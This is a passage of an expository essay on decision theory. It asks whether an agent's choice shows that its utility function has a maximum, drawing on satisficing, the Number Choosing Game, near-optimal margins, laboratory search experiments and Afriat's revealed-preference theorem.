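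Savage's axioms require utility to be bounded, which rules out some of the utility functions that lead to trouble, such as one that assigns utility n to naming the number n. But the axioms don't require any outcome to reach the bound. They allow U, whose values all lie below 1, so the objector can't use Savage's theorem to show that a utility function must have a maximum.

### Rankings that help to cause choices

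Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences are real mental states. They argue that our best economic theories describe preferences and beliefs. Scientists normally accept, at least provisionally, that the things their best theories describe exist, as they do with electrons. If economics is a normal science, economists should do the same for preferences.

They also distinguish the evidence for a theory from what the theory is about. Archaeologists study old pots, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, an economist could test a theory only against choices and still hold that the theory is about mental states. This matters for the objection because an observer who sees only the pick of 0.9 may have no evidence that the agent's inner ranking is U, but U could still be its ranking.

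If a utility function is an inner ranking, the objector must also claim that the agent always takes an option at the top of that ranking. Dietrich and List call it a "dogma" to insist that economic theories must be based on maximisation. They point to Herbert Simon's theory of *satisficing*, in which an agent looks for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Economists disagree about how well this theory explains behaviour, but Dietrich and List argue that only research can settle the question.

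An inner ranking can cause choices even if the agent never maximises it. Suppose an agent ranks numbers by U, considers them one at a time, and stops at the first whose utility is at least 0.9. The ranking explains why it rejects 0.2 and why it doesn't pick 1. To explain why it takes 0.9 instead of 0.95, we also need to know its stopping threshold and which of the two it considered first.

An agent that likes 0.9 best might make the same pick. When explanations imply the same choices, Dietrich and List recommend separating them with wider evidence, including new choice situations and what people say about their reasons. Here, we could offer the agent only 0.9 and 0.95, or ask it why it stopped.

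The philosopher Daniel Hausman's mental account of preference is more favorable to premise 2. As Beck explains it, Hausman takes preferences in economics to be *total comparative evaluations*, which rank options by everything the agent considers relevant. On this view, people don't choose against their preferences, because the evaluation already includes whatever might have led them to do so. For example, if the agent stops at 0.9 because it is tired of looking for better numbers, its total evaluation ranks "stop now with 0.9" above "keep looking and get 0.95".

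This is a good reply when continuing takes time or effort. But we can suppose that the agent names its number in one step, that every number takes the same effort to name, and that the agent has already considered everything it thinks relevant. If it still ranks every number below some other number, as it ranks 0.9 below 0.95, any number it picks will go against its total evaluation. The objector could insist that the agent must have a different evaluation, but the only reason to think so is the assumption that agents never choose against their evaluations, which is premise 2 again.

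Many philosophers who treat utilities as real treat maximisation as a standard for rational choice. In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) takes an agent's utility function to represent how desirable the agent finds each possible world. He assumes that an option is rationally permissible only because it maximises some quantity, though he argues that the quantity can vary from one decision to another. His agents choose from a finite list of options, so any such quantity has a maximum. An agent that fell short of this standard would have chosen badly but would still have the same utilities.

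### Whether an inner ranking must be computable

An objector could instead argue that a real mechanism can't contain a ranking without a maximum. Another LessWrong post, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues against what it calls *reductive utility*, a view that might support this objection. On this view, a utility function assigns a number to each complete description of the world, and a program must be able to compute that number to any desired accuracy.

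Suppose each description is an endless string of 0s and 1s. A program that computes a utility to some accuracy reads only finitely many digits before it stops, so two worlds whose descriptions agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. No such program can compute the utilities in the example of the agent that waits forever. If the digit for each day records whether the agent spends its resource, then spending it after a billion days and never spending it have the same first billion digits, even though the utility is almost 1 if the agent spends it then and 0 if it never does.

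Computability even guarantees a maximum over the set of all such strings. The extreme value theorem applies because the function, being computable, is continuous, and the set is compact in the general sense that every sequence in it has a subsequence converging to one of its members. This gives the objector a better argument than premise 2 does, because it is based on what a mechanism can compute rather than on what the agent happened to do.

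An agent chooses only from the worlds it can bring about, and these may not include the best one. For example, a program can compute U(t) = t for numbers from 0 to 1. If the agent can pick any of these numbers except 1, it has a computable utility function but no best option.

The post favors dropping the requirement that agents can compute the utility of whole worlds. In its version of the procrastination paradox, pressing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute this function for every world, because a program that checks each day for a press never finishes if the button is never pressed. But the agent only needs a probability that it will eventually press the button, which it lowers after each day without a press. According to the post, such an agent would press the button immediately. On this account, an agent can evaluate and choose between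 actions without a function that assigns utilities to complete worlds.

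## Choosing when every option can be beaten

Premise 2 could be false of agents in general but true of rational ones. On this reading, maximising utility is a standard that rational agents meet. So if a rational agent picks 0.9 from the full menu of the basic example, its utility function must have a maximum at 0.9.

This version of the objection proves less. An observer has to know that the agent is rational before inferring anything about its utility function, and a pick of 0.9 doesn't show that the agent is rational. If the agent's function is U, the standard implies only that the pick was irrational, as any other pick would have been. Whether that verdict is sensible depends on what rationality requires of an agent that has no best option.

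### The Number Choosing Game

In *The Number Choosing Game* (2016), casebash, a LessWrong user, accepts the verdict. The game works like Armstrong's first offer from Omega: a player names any finite number x and receives x units of utility. casebash defines perfect rationality, roughly, as the ability to maximise utility. If one player names x, another names x + 1, and they behave alike in every other situation, casebash counts the second as more rational because that player gets more utility. There is always a higher number, so for any player there is a possible player who is more rational, and no player is perfectly rational.

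Like Armstrong, casebash assumes that naming a long number has no downside. In another version of the game, casebash lets players name any number below 100. A player who names 99.9 could have named 99.99, so this version has no perfectly rational player either.

The objector and casebash both assume that a perfectly rational agent maximises utility. The objector infers from an agent's pick that its utility function has a maximum, while casebash takes the utility function as given and infers that no player is perfectly rational. The game's rules fix how much utility each number yields, so the objector can't reply that the player must have wanted something else.

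Several commenters on casebash's post reject the shared assumption. One of them, dxu, says that the argument begs the question, because by definition a utility maximiser can't exist where there is no maximum utility, just as an unstoppable force can't exist alongside an immovable object. If "rational" means "maximising", then the setup of the game already rules out a rational player.

Another commenter, gjm, sees no reason to adopt that definition. We can call one choice more rational than another even when no choice is the most rational. For example, naming a billion is more rational than naming 2. In reply, casebash agrees about the comparisons but keeps the definition, arguing that a perfectly rational agent should be more rational than any other. But if we rank choices in this game by the utility they yield, no choice is the most rational because another always yields more utility, and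 that doesn't show that every choice is a mistake.

A third commenter, Vaniver, compares the game to linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to constraints. A linear programme can have an optimal solution, have no solution that satisfies the constraints, or be unbounded, in which case the right response is to report that no optimum exists. This is a good answer to "Which number is best?", but another reader points out that the player still has to name one.

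The commenter Slider defines a perfect agent as one that takes a dominant option whenever there is one. An option is dominant if no other option yields more utility. The Number Choosing Game has no dominant option, so the definition doesn't restrict what a perfect agent does there, and the agent can play. An agent that always takes a dominant option can't play, because the game doesn't offer one.

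If Slider's definition is right, premise 2 holds only in the form "a rational agent takes a best option if there is one." If we see an agent that is rational in this sense pick 0.9, we can infer that either 0.9 is a best option according to its utility function or that function has no best option on this menu. To reach the objector's conclusion, we would have to rule out the second possibility, which the objection itself was supposed to do.

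An agent with utility function U can meet even the unconditional standard whenever its menu is finite. On the full menu, every option fails that standard, so it doesn't help the agent choose among them. Both points apply to an objector who could insist on the standard and say that a utility function is defective if it makes rational choice impossible.

### Wine that always improves

Some philosophers have tried to say what makes a choice reasonable in such a case. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) discusses an example John Pollock published in 1983, in which an immortal must decide when to drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine. The wine improves so steadily that on any day he would do better, all things considered, to wait one more day.

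This resembles the endless waiting described earlier, but here we can treat it as a single choice of date. Schmidtz thinks that a rational person would drink the wine at some point. That person might decide to drink it by the end of the year and then settle on New Year's Eve. They couldn't defend New Year's Eve as better than New Year's Day, but they could defend picking some day, because otherwise they would never drink the wine.

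Schmidtz's solution splits the immortal's choice into two levels. On the upper level, the immortal can pick some day or none, and picking some day is better. On the lower level, there are infinitely many days to pick from and no best one. The immortal's choice is rational on the upper level, although nothing on the lower level justifies picking that particular day.

The immortal does maximise on the upper level, where he chooses between some day and never, but his ranking of the days still has no maximum. The upper level also gives him little guidance about which day to pick, because tomorrow and a day ten thousand years from now are both better than never. By the same reasoning, the agent in the basic example should avoid t = 1 and pick some number below it, and one millionth and 0.99 both meet that requirement. Schmidtz explains why it is rational to pick something, but we need a further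 standard to explain why 0.99 is a much better pick than one millionth.

Pollock came to doubt that the aim of decision-making is to find the best option. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) argues that agents often have to choose whole groups of actions, or plans, and that finding an optimal plan is not the goal of rational choice, however "optimal" is defined. On his account, decision-making goes on indefinitely without a precise target. If he is right, the standard in premise 2 is mistaken even for many decisions that don't involve endlessly improving wine.

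### The trust and the best world

Landesman (1995), in *When to terminate a charitable trust?*, raises the problem for utilitarians, who want to maximise total human welfare. A founder has to choose when a charitable trust will end and spend its money. Compound interest makes the fund larger every year, and people will still be in need, so whatever date the founder chooses, a later one might have helped more people.

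*The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a donor who tells the executors to keep investing the money until it will do as much good as possible. If the money can always do more good later, they never spend it. The post discusses two possible reasons to stop waiting. The fund might one day be large enough to solve all the world's problems, though not if the cost of solving them grows faster than the fund. The universe will also eventually end, so the executors should spend the money while there are still people to help.

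Both replies add facts about the world that limit what waiting can achieve, and neither depends on inferring what the donor wants from the date in the deed. Suppose, as in the post, that the money doubles every 50 years and the good it can do doubles too. A founder who orders the trust to end after 200 years could have done twice as much good by choosing 250. It would be strange to conclude that she prefers the smaller benefit, since she had to write some date and a later one would always have done more good.

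Philosophers of religion discuss a version of this problem when they ask which world God should create if every possible world is worse than some other. Almeida (2006), in *The Unreal Problem of No Best World*, reports that some theists take the lack of a best world as grounds for creating one that is less than the best, while some atheists take it as grounds for creating none. He sets out the assumptions about rationality that would make the lack of a best world a problem for an ideally rational agent. He argues that at least one of them, which he calls the Rational Perfection Principle, is invalid in the relevant models, so the agent faces no such problem.

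An ideally rational agent can't excuse its choice by a lack of time, knowledge or skill. If Almeida is right, even this agent isn't always irrational when it chooses an option worse than another it could have chosen. His approach also separates two claims that the objection treats as one. The lack of a best world is a fact about the options, but criticising the chooser also requires a principle of rationality, such as premise 2.

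### Near-optimal choices

Instead of asking whether an option is best, we can ask how far it falls short. Let S be the supremum of the available utilities, and let ε (epsilon) be a margin greater than 0. A choice x is *near-optimal*, for that margin, if

U(x) ≥ S − ε.

If the supremum S of the available utilities is finite, then for any ε > 0 some option has a utility within ε of S, because for any number below S, some available utility is higher. An agent can therefore follow the rule "choose an option within ε of S" even on menus that have no best option.

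This gives us a weaker replacement for premise 2. Suppose we know that an agent's choices are near-optimal for a margin ε. If it chooses x, we can infer that U(x) is at least S − ε. This means that no option on the menu would have given it more than ε extra utility, though some option might still have been better than x.

In the basic example, S is 1. A choice of 0.99 falls short by 0.01, so it is near-optimal for a margin of 0.01 or more, but not for a margin of 0.001. Now suppose we don't know the agent's utility function, but we do know that it keeps to a margin of 0.01. Its choice of 0.99 rules out some candidates and leaves others:

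| Candidate function on the full menu | Supremum | Utility of 0.99 | Shortfall | Fits the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes |
| U, but with U(1) raised to 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes |
| U, but with U(1) raised to 2 | 2 | 0.99 | 1.01 | no |
| 1 minus the distance from 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 minus the distance from 0.5 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | no |

The choice shows that the agent isn't aiming for the middle of the range. But it fits U, which has no maximum, as well as two functions that have one. Under the original premise 2, only the function that peaks at 0.99 would fit.

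The margin is meaningful only once we fix the scale of U. If we divided every value of U by 100, all the options would lie within 0.01 of the new supremum, and any choice would pass. So we first have to fix the zero and the unit, for instance by the method of gambles, and then state the margin in that unit.

### When there is no ceiling

In the Number Choosing Game, the utilities have no finite supremum, so there is no number S from which to subtract a margin. The condition can be stated without S: a choice is near-optimal if no other option beats it by more than ε. No choice in the game meets this condition for any ε, even a trillion, because whatever number n the player names, some number is larger than n + ε. A percentage margin also fails, because the player could have named 2n.

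The player needs a rule that doesn't refer to the top of the range. One is Simon's satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. *A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) describes an agent that takes the first option it considers whose utility exceeds a threshold. A player with a threshold of a million can name a million and one and stop. If we know the threshold, we can infer that the chosen option's utility is above a million, but not how much more the player could have had.

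When the utilities have a finite supremum S, we can turn a margin ε into a threshold of S − ε. Without a supremum, the threshold has to come from something else, such as what the agent needs or expects. A threshold can also be too high. No option in the basic example has a utility of 1, so an agent that insists on 1 will reject every number it considers. Sandorf and colleagues give their agents a backup rule for such cases, such as maximising, taking the last option or choosing at random. Maximising wouldn't work as a backup in the basic example.

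Schmidtz, who also treats satisficing as a rule for ending a search, contrasts it with two kinds of optimising. A simple optimiser stops when she thinks she has found the best option. A subtler one stops when she thinks that searching further would lose her more than it gains. Schmidtz warns against assuming that every satisficer is really an optimiser of the second kind, since people often don't do the calculations this would require or have the information for them. The difference is clear in Casebash's game, where looking for a larger number loses the player nothing, so the subtler optimiser has no more reason to stop than the simple one.

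But Schmidtz also sets a limit on satisficing that seems to cause trouble. Suppose someone selling a house receives two offers at once, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000. Both are satisfactory, and she prefers the larger. She can't justify taking the smaller by saying it is good enough, because the larger is good enough too. Schmidtz concludes that it can't be rational to choose something because it is satisfactory while recognising a clearly better alternative.

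A player who names a million and one, knowing that two million was available, knowingly passes over a better option. So does the immortal who drinks his wine on New Year's Eve. Schmidtz defends the immortal, and he can do so because the immortal's case differs from the seller's. The seller could have avoided the fault by accepting the larger offer, but if the immortal waits until New Year's Day, he is open to the same complaint about the day after. It is reasonable to criticise someone for passing over a better option when she could have taken one that nothing beats. If there is no such option, the complaint applies to every choice and can't be a reason to prefer one of them.

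### Is the margin arbitrary?

Choosing a margin is another decision with no best option, so U can't determine which margin the agent should choose. With a margin of 0.01, the agent is sure of getting at least 0.99. With a margin of 0.005, it is sure of at least 0.995, and halving the margin again would be better still. A margin of 0 is impossible because no option would meet it.

This is correct, but it matters less than it seems to when the utilities have a ceiling. An agent that moves from 0.99 to 0.995 gains 0.005, and any number of further halvings would add less than another 0.005. However arbitrary the margin of 0.01 is, no other margin could have gained the agent more than 0.01.

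An arbitrary threshold matters more in a game without a ceiling. Doubling a threshold of a million gains at least about a million units, doubling it again gains about two million, and the gains keep growing. casebash similarly argues that a player who names a billion has passed up vastly more than he got, just like a player who names 2, whom we may think stupid for not trying a billion.

The agent can often find a reason for its margin outside U. House-hunters, for example, give themselves a month to look because they have other things to do. Schmidtz's example of toothpaste shows why such limits can't always be exact. Finding the precise point at which comparing brands stops being worthwhile would take information that isn't worth gathering for toothpaste. He says it can be more rational to aim to be "tolerably close to an optimum". But these reasons all depend on what the agent gives up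 by searching and deliberating, so they disappear if someone compensates the agent for all of it.

When every option can be beaten, the agent needs a *stopping rule*, which makes it settle on one option even though a better one is available. Two agents with the same utility function can have different stopping rules. For example, an agent with a margin of 0.01 may pick 0.99 while another with a margin of 0.001 picks 0.999, even though both rank every pair of numbers the same way. It would be a mistake to explain these picks by different utility functions, because only the stopping rules differ.

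Arbitrary choices also arise when there is a maximum. A commuter who is late for her train grabs one of several blouses that would all do equally well. If they tie for best, her utility function has a maximum but doesn't determine which blouse she takes. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser call this *picking*. The agent is indifferent between the options but prefers having either one to having neither. Schmidtz points out that the immortal has to pick without being indifferent, since no two dates for drinking the wine are equally good. His position is less comfortable than the commuter's because, whichever date he picks, another would have been better. But in both cases something other than the agent's preferences has to determine the choice.

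### Choosing at random

In the basic example, no lottery over the numbers is best either. We have already seen this for lotteries over finitely many options, and it also holds for lotteries with infinitely many possible results. Every option falls short of 1 by a positive amount, so any lottery has some positive chance p of a shortfall of at least some positive size d. The expected shortfall is then at least p × d, which is more than 0, so the expected utility is less than 1.

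For instance, an agent could give probability 1/2 to the number 1/2, probability 1/4 to 3/4, probability 1/8 to 7/8 and so on. The expected shortfall from 1 is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which adds up to 1/3, so the lottery is worth 2/3. The agent would do better to name 0.7. Every other lottery is also worse than naming some number outright.

In the Number Choosing Game, by contrast, the player can use a lottery like act F in the discussion of Savage's bound, naming 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected utility is infinite, although every prize is finite. Two commenters on casebash's post noticed that this is the structure of the St Petersburg paradox, a classic puzzle about a coin-tossing gamble.

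This lottery has a higher expected utility than naming any particular number. But half the time the player ends up with 2, and the chance of naming a million or more is only 1 in 524,288. Whatever number comes up, the player would have done better to name the next one. A second lottery that adds 1 to every number in the first gives more in every case, yet both have infinite expected utility, so they rank equally by that measure. An agent that prefers a lottery that gives more in every case still has no best option, because 1 can always be added again.

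Infinite expected utilities also conflict with the axioms discussed earlier. The commenter hairyfigment argues that casebash's scenario contradicts itself for this reason, if "utility" has its usual meaning. To answer such worries, casebash points to the version with numbers below 100, where every expected utility is finite but no choice is best.

Some descriptions of a random choice don't describe a possible lottery. One reader suggested drawing from all the positive numbers, with the probability of each proportional to its size. No such distribution exists, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the total of these would be infinite. For a similar reason, the player can't give every whole number an equal chance. If each number's chance is 0, the total is 0, and if it is anything more, the total is infinite.

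In Casebash's coin game, expected utility has no maximum. A player starts with 100 units and decides in advance how many times to flip a coin. Each head triples the total, and a single tail reduces it to zero. One flip has an expected utility of 150, and each further flip multiplies that by 1.5. With ten flips, the player has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 5,904,900 units, for an expected utility of about 5,767. Eleven flips would be better, and the same is true of adding a flip to any finite number, but a player who commits to flipping forever is certain to get nothing.

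### Stopping at "good enough" in the laboratory

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people search until they find something good enough. Students at New York University chose among sums of money, shown on a screen as additions and subtractions written out in words. They wanted the largest sum but had to do the arithmetic to find it. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and in the main treatments each option involved either three operations or seven.

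In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option almost 38 per cent of the time and earned on average $3.12 less per round than it would have paid, a shortfall of 17 per cent. They missed it in about 7 per cent of rounds with ten simple options and about 65 per cent of rounds with forty complicated ones.

A second experiment tracked how 76 students' choices changed as they searched. They could switch their selection at any time, but only the option selected at a random moment within two minutes counted. They didn't know the moment in advance, so they had good reason to switch to a larger sum as soon as they found one. Most of their switches were to larger sums, as one would expect if they worked out the options one by one.

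Caplin and colleagues then estimated the sum at which the students stopped looking. They assumed that all students facing the same kind of list shared one stopping level, apart from random variation:

| Number of options | Stopping level with 3 operations | Stopping level with 7 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

The rule that students keep searching below this level and stop above it fitted about 86 per cent of the observations for simple options and 78 per cent for complicated ones. Stopping at random would have fitted 50 per cent. A rule of searching for a fixed time fitted poorly, because students who found a large sum straight away stopped quickly, while those who switched most often took much longer. Arithmetical mistakes alone didn't explain the results. They would have had to be implausibly large, and a model based on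 them predicted better choices from long, complicated lists than the students made.

The students' stopping levels only partly fit the idea that they were maximising money minus effort. The levels were lower for complicated options, which fits because more arithmetic takes more effort. But in Caplin and colleagues' model of optimal search, the stopping level doesn't depend on the length of the list, whereas the students' levels rose with it. The model also implies that the level should fall over time in the second experiment, because a later switch is less likely to count, but the researchers found no evidence of this. They suggest that the students may have used a rule of thumb that works adequately in many situations, rather than fine-tuning it to each one.

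Every list in the experiment was finite and had a best option, so the results don't show what people do when there is none. The students also differ from an agent that picks 0.9 while knowing that 0.95 is available, since a student who stopped early usually hadn't worked out which option was better. Caplin and Dean (2011) explain in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that choosing one option over another shows a preference when the person has complete information, but after an incomplete search it may only mean that the person didn't know about the better option. The experiment is good evidence that people stop at a threshold when searching is hard work, but weaker evidence that they would knowingly choose a worse option.

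An observer can go badly wrong by assuming that a choice maximises utility over everything on the screen. About half the students in the second experiment tended to search from top to bottom, and they were more likely to miss the largest sum when it was low on the screen. On the objector's reading, students who missed a larger sum near the bottom preferred less money to more.

The objector could instead claim that people maximise over the options they have considered. An eye-tracking study by Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) gives this some support. Its subjects, working under time pressure, were good at choosing the best of the items they had seen, and they stopped searching by a rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. But suppose an agent in the basic example considers only 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and picks 0.99. It has maximised over those three options, and the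 function it maximised may well be U, which has a maximum on that list.

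## What a few observed choices can show

Another part of the objection is that the agent's act shows its true utility function. To test this, suppose that premise 2 is true and that the agent in the basic example picks 0.99 from the full menu. How much can we learn from this pick about its utility function?

### One act, many functions

Each of these functions has a maximum at 0.99:

- The *spike* gives 1 to the option 0.99 and 0 to every other option.
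- The *peak* gives each option minus its distance from 0.99, so 0.99 gets 0 and everything else gets less.
- The *plateau* gives t to each option up to 0.99, then 0.99 to every option between 0.99 and 1, and 0 to t = 1.

They disagree with U, and with each other, about which of two options is better:

| Pair of options | U | Spike | Peak | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.991 and 0.999 | 0.999 | tie | 0.991 | tie |
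| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.5 | tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | tie | 1 | 0.5 |

We can also raise U(0.99) to 2 and leave the rest of U alone. The new function has its maximum at 0.99 and still ranks 0.999 above 0.991. Some functions that fit the pick favour 0.991, some favour 0.999 and some favour neither, so the pick doesn't show which of the two the agent prefers, if either.

This happens because an option maximises utility if it is at least as good as each of the others. Picking 0.99 therefore shows how 0.99 compares with the rest, but not how the rest compare with each other. Even a menu of 100 options has 4,950 pairs, and a single choice gives information about only 99 of them.

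Adopting the simplest function that fits, as the objector could suggest, wouldn't clearly favour the peak, because each explanation has one number fitted to the agent's pick. The peak is simple, but its formula contains the number 0.99, which we got by watching the agent. U doesn't contain that number, but to explain the pick with U we have to add a stopping rule, such as a margin of 0.01, and we get that margin from the pick too.

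### The Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function

The spike is a small version of a function that comes up in online arguments about whether people maximise utility. That function assigns 1 to every possible history of the universe in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. Critics call it the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the story of a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

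People usually bring up this function to defend the claim that, for any behaviour, there is a utility function that reproduces it. Critics don't deny this, but they object that the function can't be used to predict anything, because nobody can write it down until the agent has acted. If our agent had picked 0.4, we would have put the spike at 0.4. One critic compares this to a theory of physics that labels whatever happens "true" and whatever doesn't happen "false".

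The critics also argue that the function, which gives every history either 1 or 0, isn't a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense because it can't value gambles correctly. A lottery with an even chance of a history worth 1 or a history worth 0 should be worth 0.5. But if someone holds that lottery, it is part of the history, so the function can't give it 0.5.

Infinitely many utility functions fit any given behaviour, and some are simpler and more useful than this one. But if we choose among them for their simplicity or usefulness, the act itself doesn't show which one is the agent's.

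*puzzles for some*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar reply about a person who accepts one gamble in a series but refuses the next, which is the same gamble on strictly better terms. These choices make no sense if each one expresses the person's attitude to expected payoffs. The post grants that some combination of probabilities and utilities would reproduce them, but denies that we have to interpret them that way. The person may endorse a rule for the whole series that balances risk and reward acceptably. An agent that stops at 0.99 could explain its choice in the same way.

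### Testing a series of purchases

Several choices from different menus are better evidence than one. Economists often work with a record of shopping trips that lists the prices and the bundle of goods the shopper bought on each trip. A utility function *rationalises* the record if, on every trip, the bundle bought has at least as much utility as any other bundle the shopper could have bought for the same money.

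If a consumer buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, her purchase directly reveals that she likes x at least as much as y. If y would have cost less, it reveals that she strictly prefers x, because she could have bought y and had money left for something extra. These comparisons can be chained, so if one purchase places x above y and another places y above z, then x is above z.

The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, requires that if one of these chains places x at least as high as y, no purchase directly reveals a strict preference for y over x. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives a simple violation. A shopper buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when their prices are 1 and 2. Later she buys two of the first and one of the second when the prices are 2 and 1. Each time she spends 5, although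 the other bundle would have cost only 4. Her choices therefore reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which no utility function allows.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of choices contains no circles like this, and so satisfies GARP, then some continuous, increasing and concave utility function rationalises it. (Concave means, roughly, that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding mixture of their utilities.) When all prices are positive, the bundles a shopper can afford form a compact set. By the extreme value theorem, Afriat's function therefore has a maximum on every such budget, including unobserved ones.

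Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018), in *Revealed Price Preference*, describe the standard way to build the function. For each purchase x_t at prices p_t, we choose a utility level φ_t and a positive weight λ_t such that, for every other purchase x_s,

φ_s ≤ φ_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

Here p_t·(x_s − x_t) is the extra cost of x_s over x_t at the prices p_t. GARP guarantees that suitable numbers φ_t and λ_t exist. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of φ_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t) over all purchases t.

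Any bundle that the shopper could have afforded when she bought x_t cost no more than x_t. Its value for that purchase is therefore at most φ_t, and the smallest of its values can't be higher. The conditions on the numbers ensure that x_t itself gets exactly φ_t, so x_t is a best bundle among those she could have afforded.

### Two purchases that fit opposite rankings

Deb and colleagues also give an example of how much a record of choices can leave open. A shopper buys 3 units of fresh produce and 1 of pizza when both cost 1 per unit. On her next trip, produce costs 2 and pizza still costs 1, and she buys 1 unit of produce and 4 of pizza. On each trip, the bundle she bought on the other trip would have cost more than she spent, so we can't tell from either purchase which bundle she prefers.

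Afriat's construction gives functions that rank the bundles in either order. Let q be the amount of produce and z the amount of pizza. Function V is the smaller of q + z and 2q + z − 1, and function W is the smaller of q + z and 2q + z − 3.

| Bundle | Cost on first trip | Cost on second trip | V | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 produce, 1 pizza | 4 (bought) | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 produce, 4 pizza | 5 | 6 (bought) | 5 | 3 |

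On the first trip she spent 4, so every bundle she could buy had q + z of at most 4, and neither function could exceed 4. On the second trip 2q + z was at most 6, so V could not exceed 5 and W could not exceed 3. Her purchases reach these maximum values, so both functions rationalise both trips. But V ranks the pizza-heavy bundle above her other purchase, while W ranks it below.

Deb and colleagues explain that the utility functions that rationalise a record all rank one bundle at least as high as another only when a chain of purchases establishes that ranking.

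The shopper's recorded choices also don't show whether her utility function has a maximum on other budgets. Suppose her utility is V, except that it is 10 lower for any bundle without pizza. She bought some pizza on both trips, so this function fits her choices as well as V does. Now suppose produce costs 1, pizza costs 2 and she has 6 to spend. Under V, her best bundle is 6 units of produce. Under the new function, no bundle is best, because she can always do better by buying less pizza, as long as she still buys some.

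Afriat's function therefore has a maximum on every budget because of how we construct it, not because of anything we learned about the shopper. If the record satisfies GARP, we can always choose a continuous function that fits it, even if a discontinuous one produced the purchases.

More data doesn't remove this freedom. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (De Pascale and Pegon, 2026) extends Afriat's theorem to infinite records, using a weaker axiom and a weaker kind of fit. Under this kind of fit, every strictly cheaper bundle has to be worse than the one bought. De Pascale and Pegon point out that, "despite what the adjective 'revealed' suggests", the theorem shows only that a fitting function exists. The data don't determine a unique one.

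### What gives the test its content

GARP would not test anything without a further assumption. A function that gives every bundle the same utility would rationalise any record, because every purchase would tie for best. Economists exclude it by assuming that the shopper is *locally non-satiated*, meaning that near any bundle there is another she would like better. She still has a best bundle among those she can afford, because the better ones nearby cost too much.

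The objector can't use this assumption in the basic example. The agent could have picked any option near 0.99, so if its function has a maximum at 0.99, none of those options is better. The spike, the peak and the plateau therefore all violate the assumption, as does every other function with a maximum at 0.99.

If the objector keeps the assumption, no function rationalises a pick of 0.99, so the pick is evidence against premise 2. If the objector drops it, then for any pick, some function rationalises it. A function that treats all the picks as ties would rationalise even a different pick every day. Since any behaviour would then fit premise 2, the agent's behaviour couldn't count for or against it.

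### Why was there a choice to observe?

A footnote in Deb and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the objector a better argument. Suppose a shopper's recorded choices fit a utility function, but only one that isn't guaranteed to have a maximum in general. They argue that this undermines the hypothesis that the shopper maximises it, because it is then unclear why an optimum existed in the observed cases. This argument relies on the premise that a theory of choice should explain why there was a choice at all, rather than on defining utility by choice.

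The problem arises in Deb and colleagues' own model, which has no fixed budget. They explain in their 2021 revision that researchers outside the laboratory almost never see everything a shopper buys, or her true budget, especially if she can save and borrow. So the model lets her buy any bundle, but her utility falls as she spends more, since that leaves her less for other things. Her option set is unbounded, so a best bundle may not exist.

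The test for this model compares prices instead of bundles. If the goods a shopper bought at one set of prices would have cost less at another, she is better off at the other set. The axiom again rules out circles. Suppose she buys four units of the first good at prices 2 and 1, and one unit of the second good at prices 1 and 2. The first purchase cost 8 but would have cost 4 at the second prices, and the second cost 2 but would have cost 1 at the first prices. Each set of prices is then better for her than the other, so the model can't fit these purchases.

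Deb and colleagues prove that any record that passes the test fits a continuous, concave function that has a maximum at every set of positive prices. They guarantee the maximum by subtracting a penalty from the shopper's utility when she spends more than a limit M, which they set above anything she spent in the record. The penalty could be the cube of the excess, for instance, which makes very high spending extremely unattractive.

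The observed purchases stay optimal, because the penalty doesn't affect them and can only make the alternatives worse. Far above M, each extra unit of spending adds more to the penalty than the goods can add to her utility. Any sequence of better and better bundles therefore stays within a bounded region, where the extreme value theorem guarantees a best one.

To see what the penalty does, suppose a shopper buys a single good and her utility is 2x − e, where x is the number of units she buys and e is what she spends. At a price of 2, each unit adds as much utility as it costs, so all amounts are equally good and a purchase of 5 units fits. At a price of 1, each unit adds 1 more than it costs, so there is no best amount. If we set M at 20 and subtract the cube of the number of units above M, the best amount at a price of 1 is about 20.6 units. With M at 100, it is about 100.6. Both penalized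 functions still fit the purchase of 5 units at a price of 2.

The penalty ensures that there is a best amount, but the researcher's choice of M determines what it is. Deb and colleagues use the model to predict purchases and to compare how well off people are at different prices, so they have good reasons to want a maximum at all prices. But the fact that a useful model requires a maximum doesn't show that this shopper would stop near 20.6 units, or that her own utility function includes the penalty.

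The footnote's argument counts against the hypothesis that the agent in the basic example has utility function U and always maximises, since that hypothesis can't explain any pick from the full menu. But we can keep U if we suppose instead that the agent stops at the first number it considers that is within 0.01 of the supremum. This would explain why it picked something and why the number was at least 0.99.

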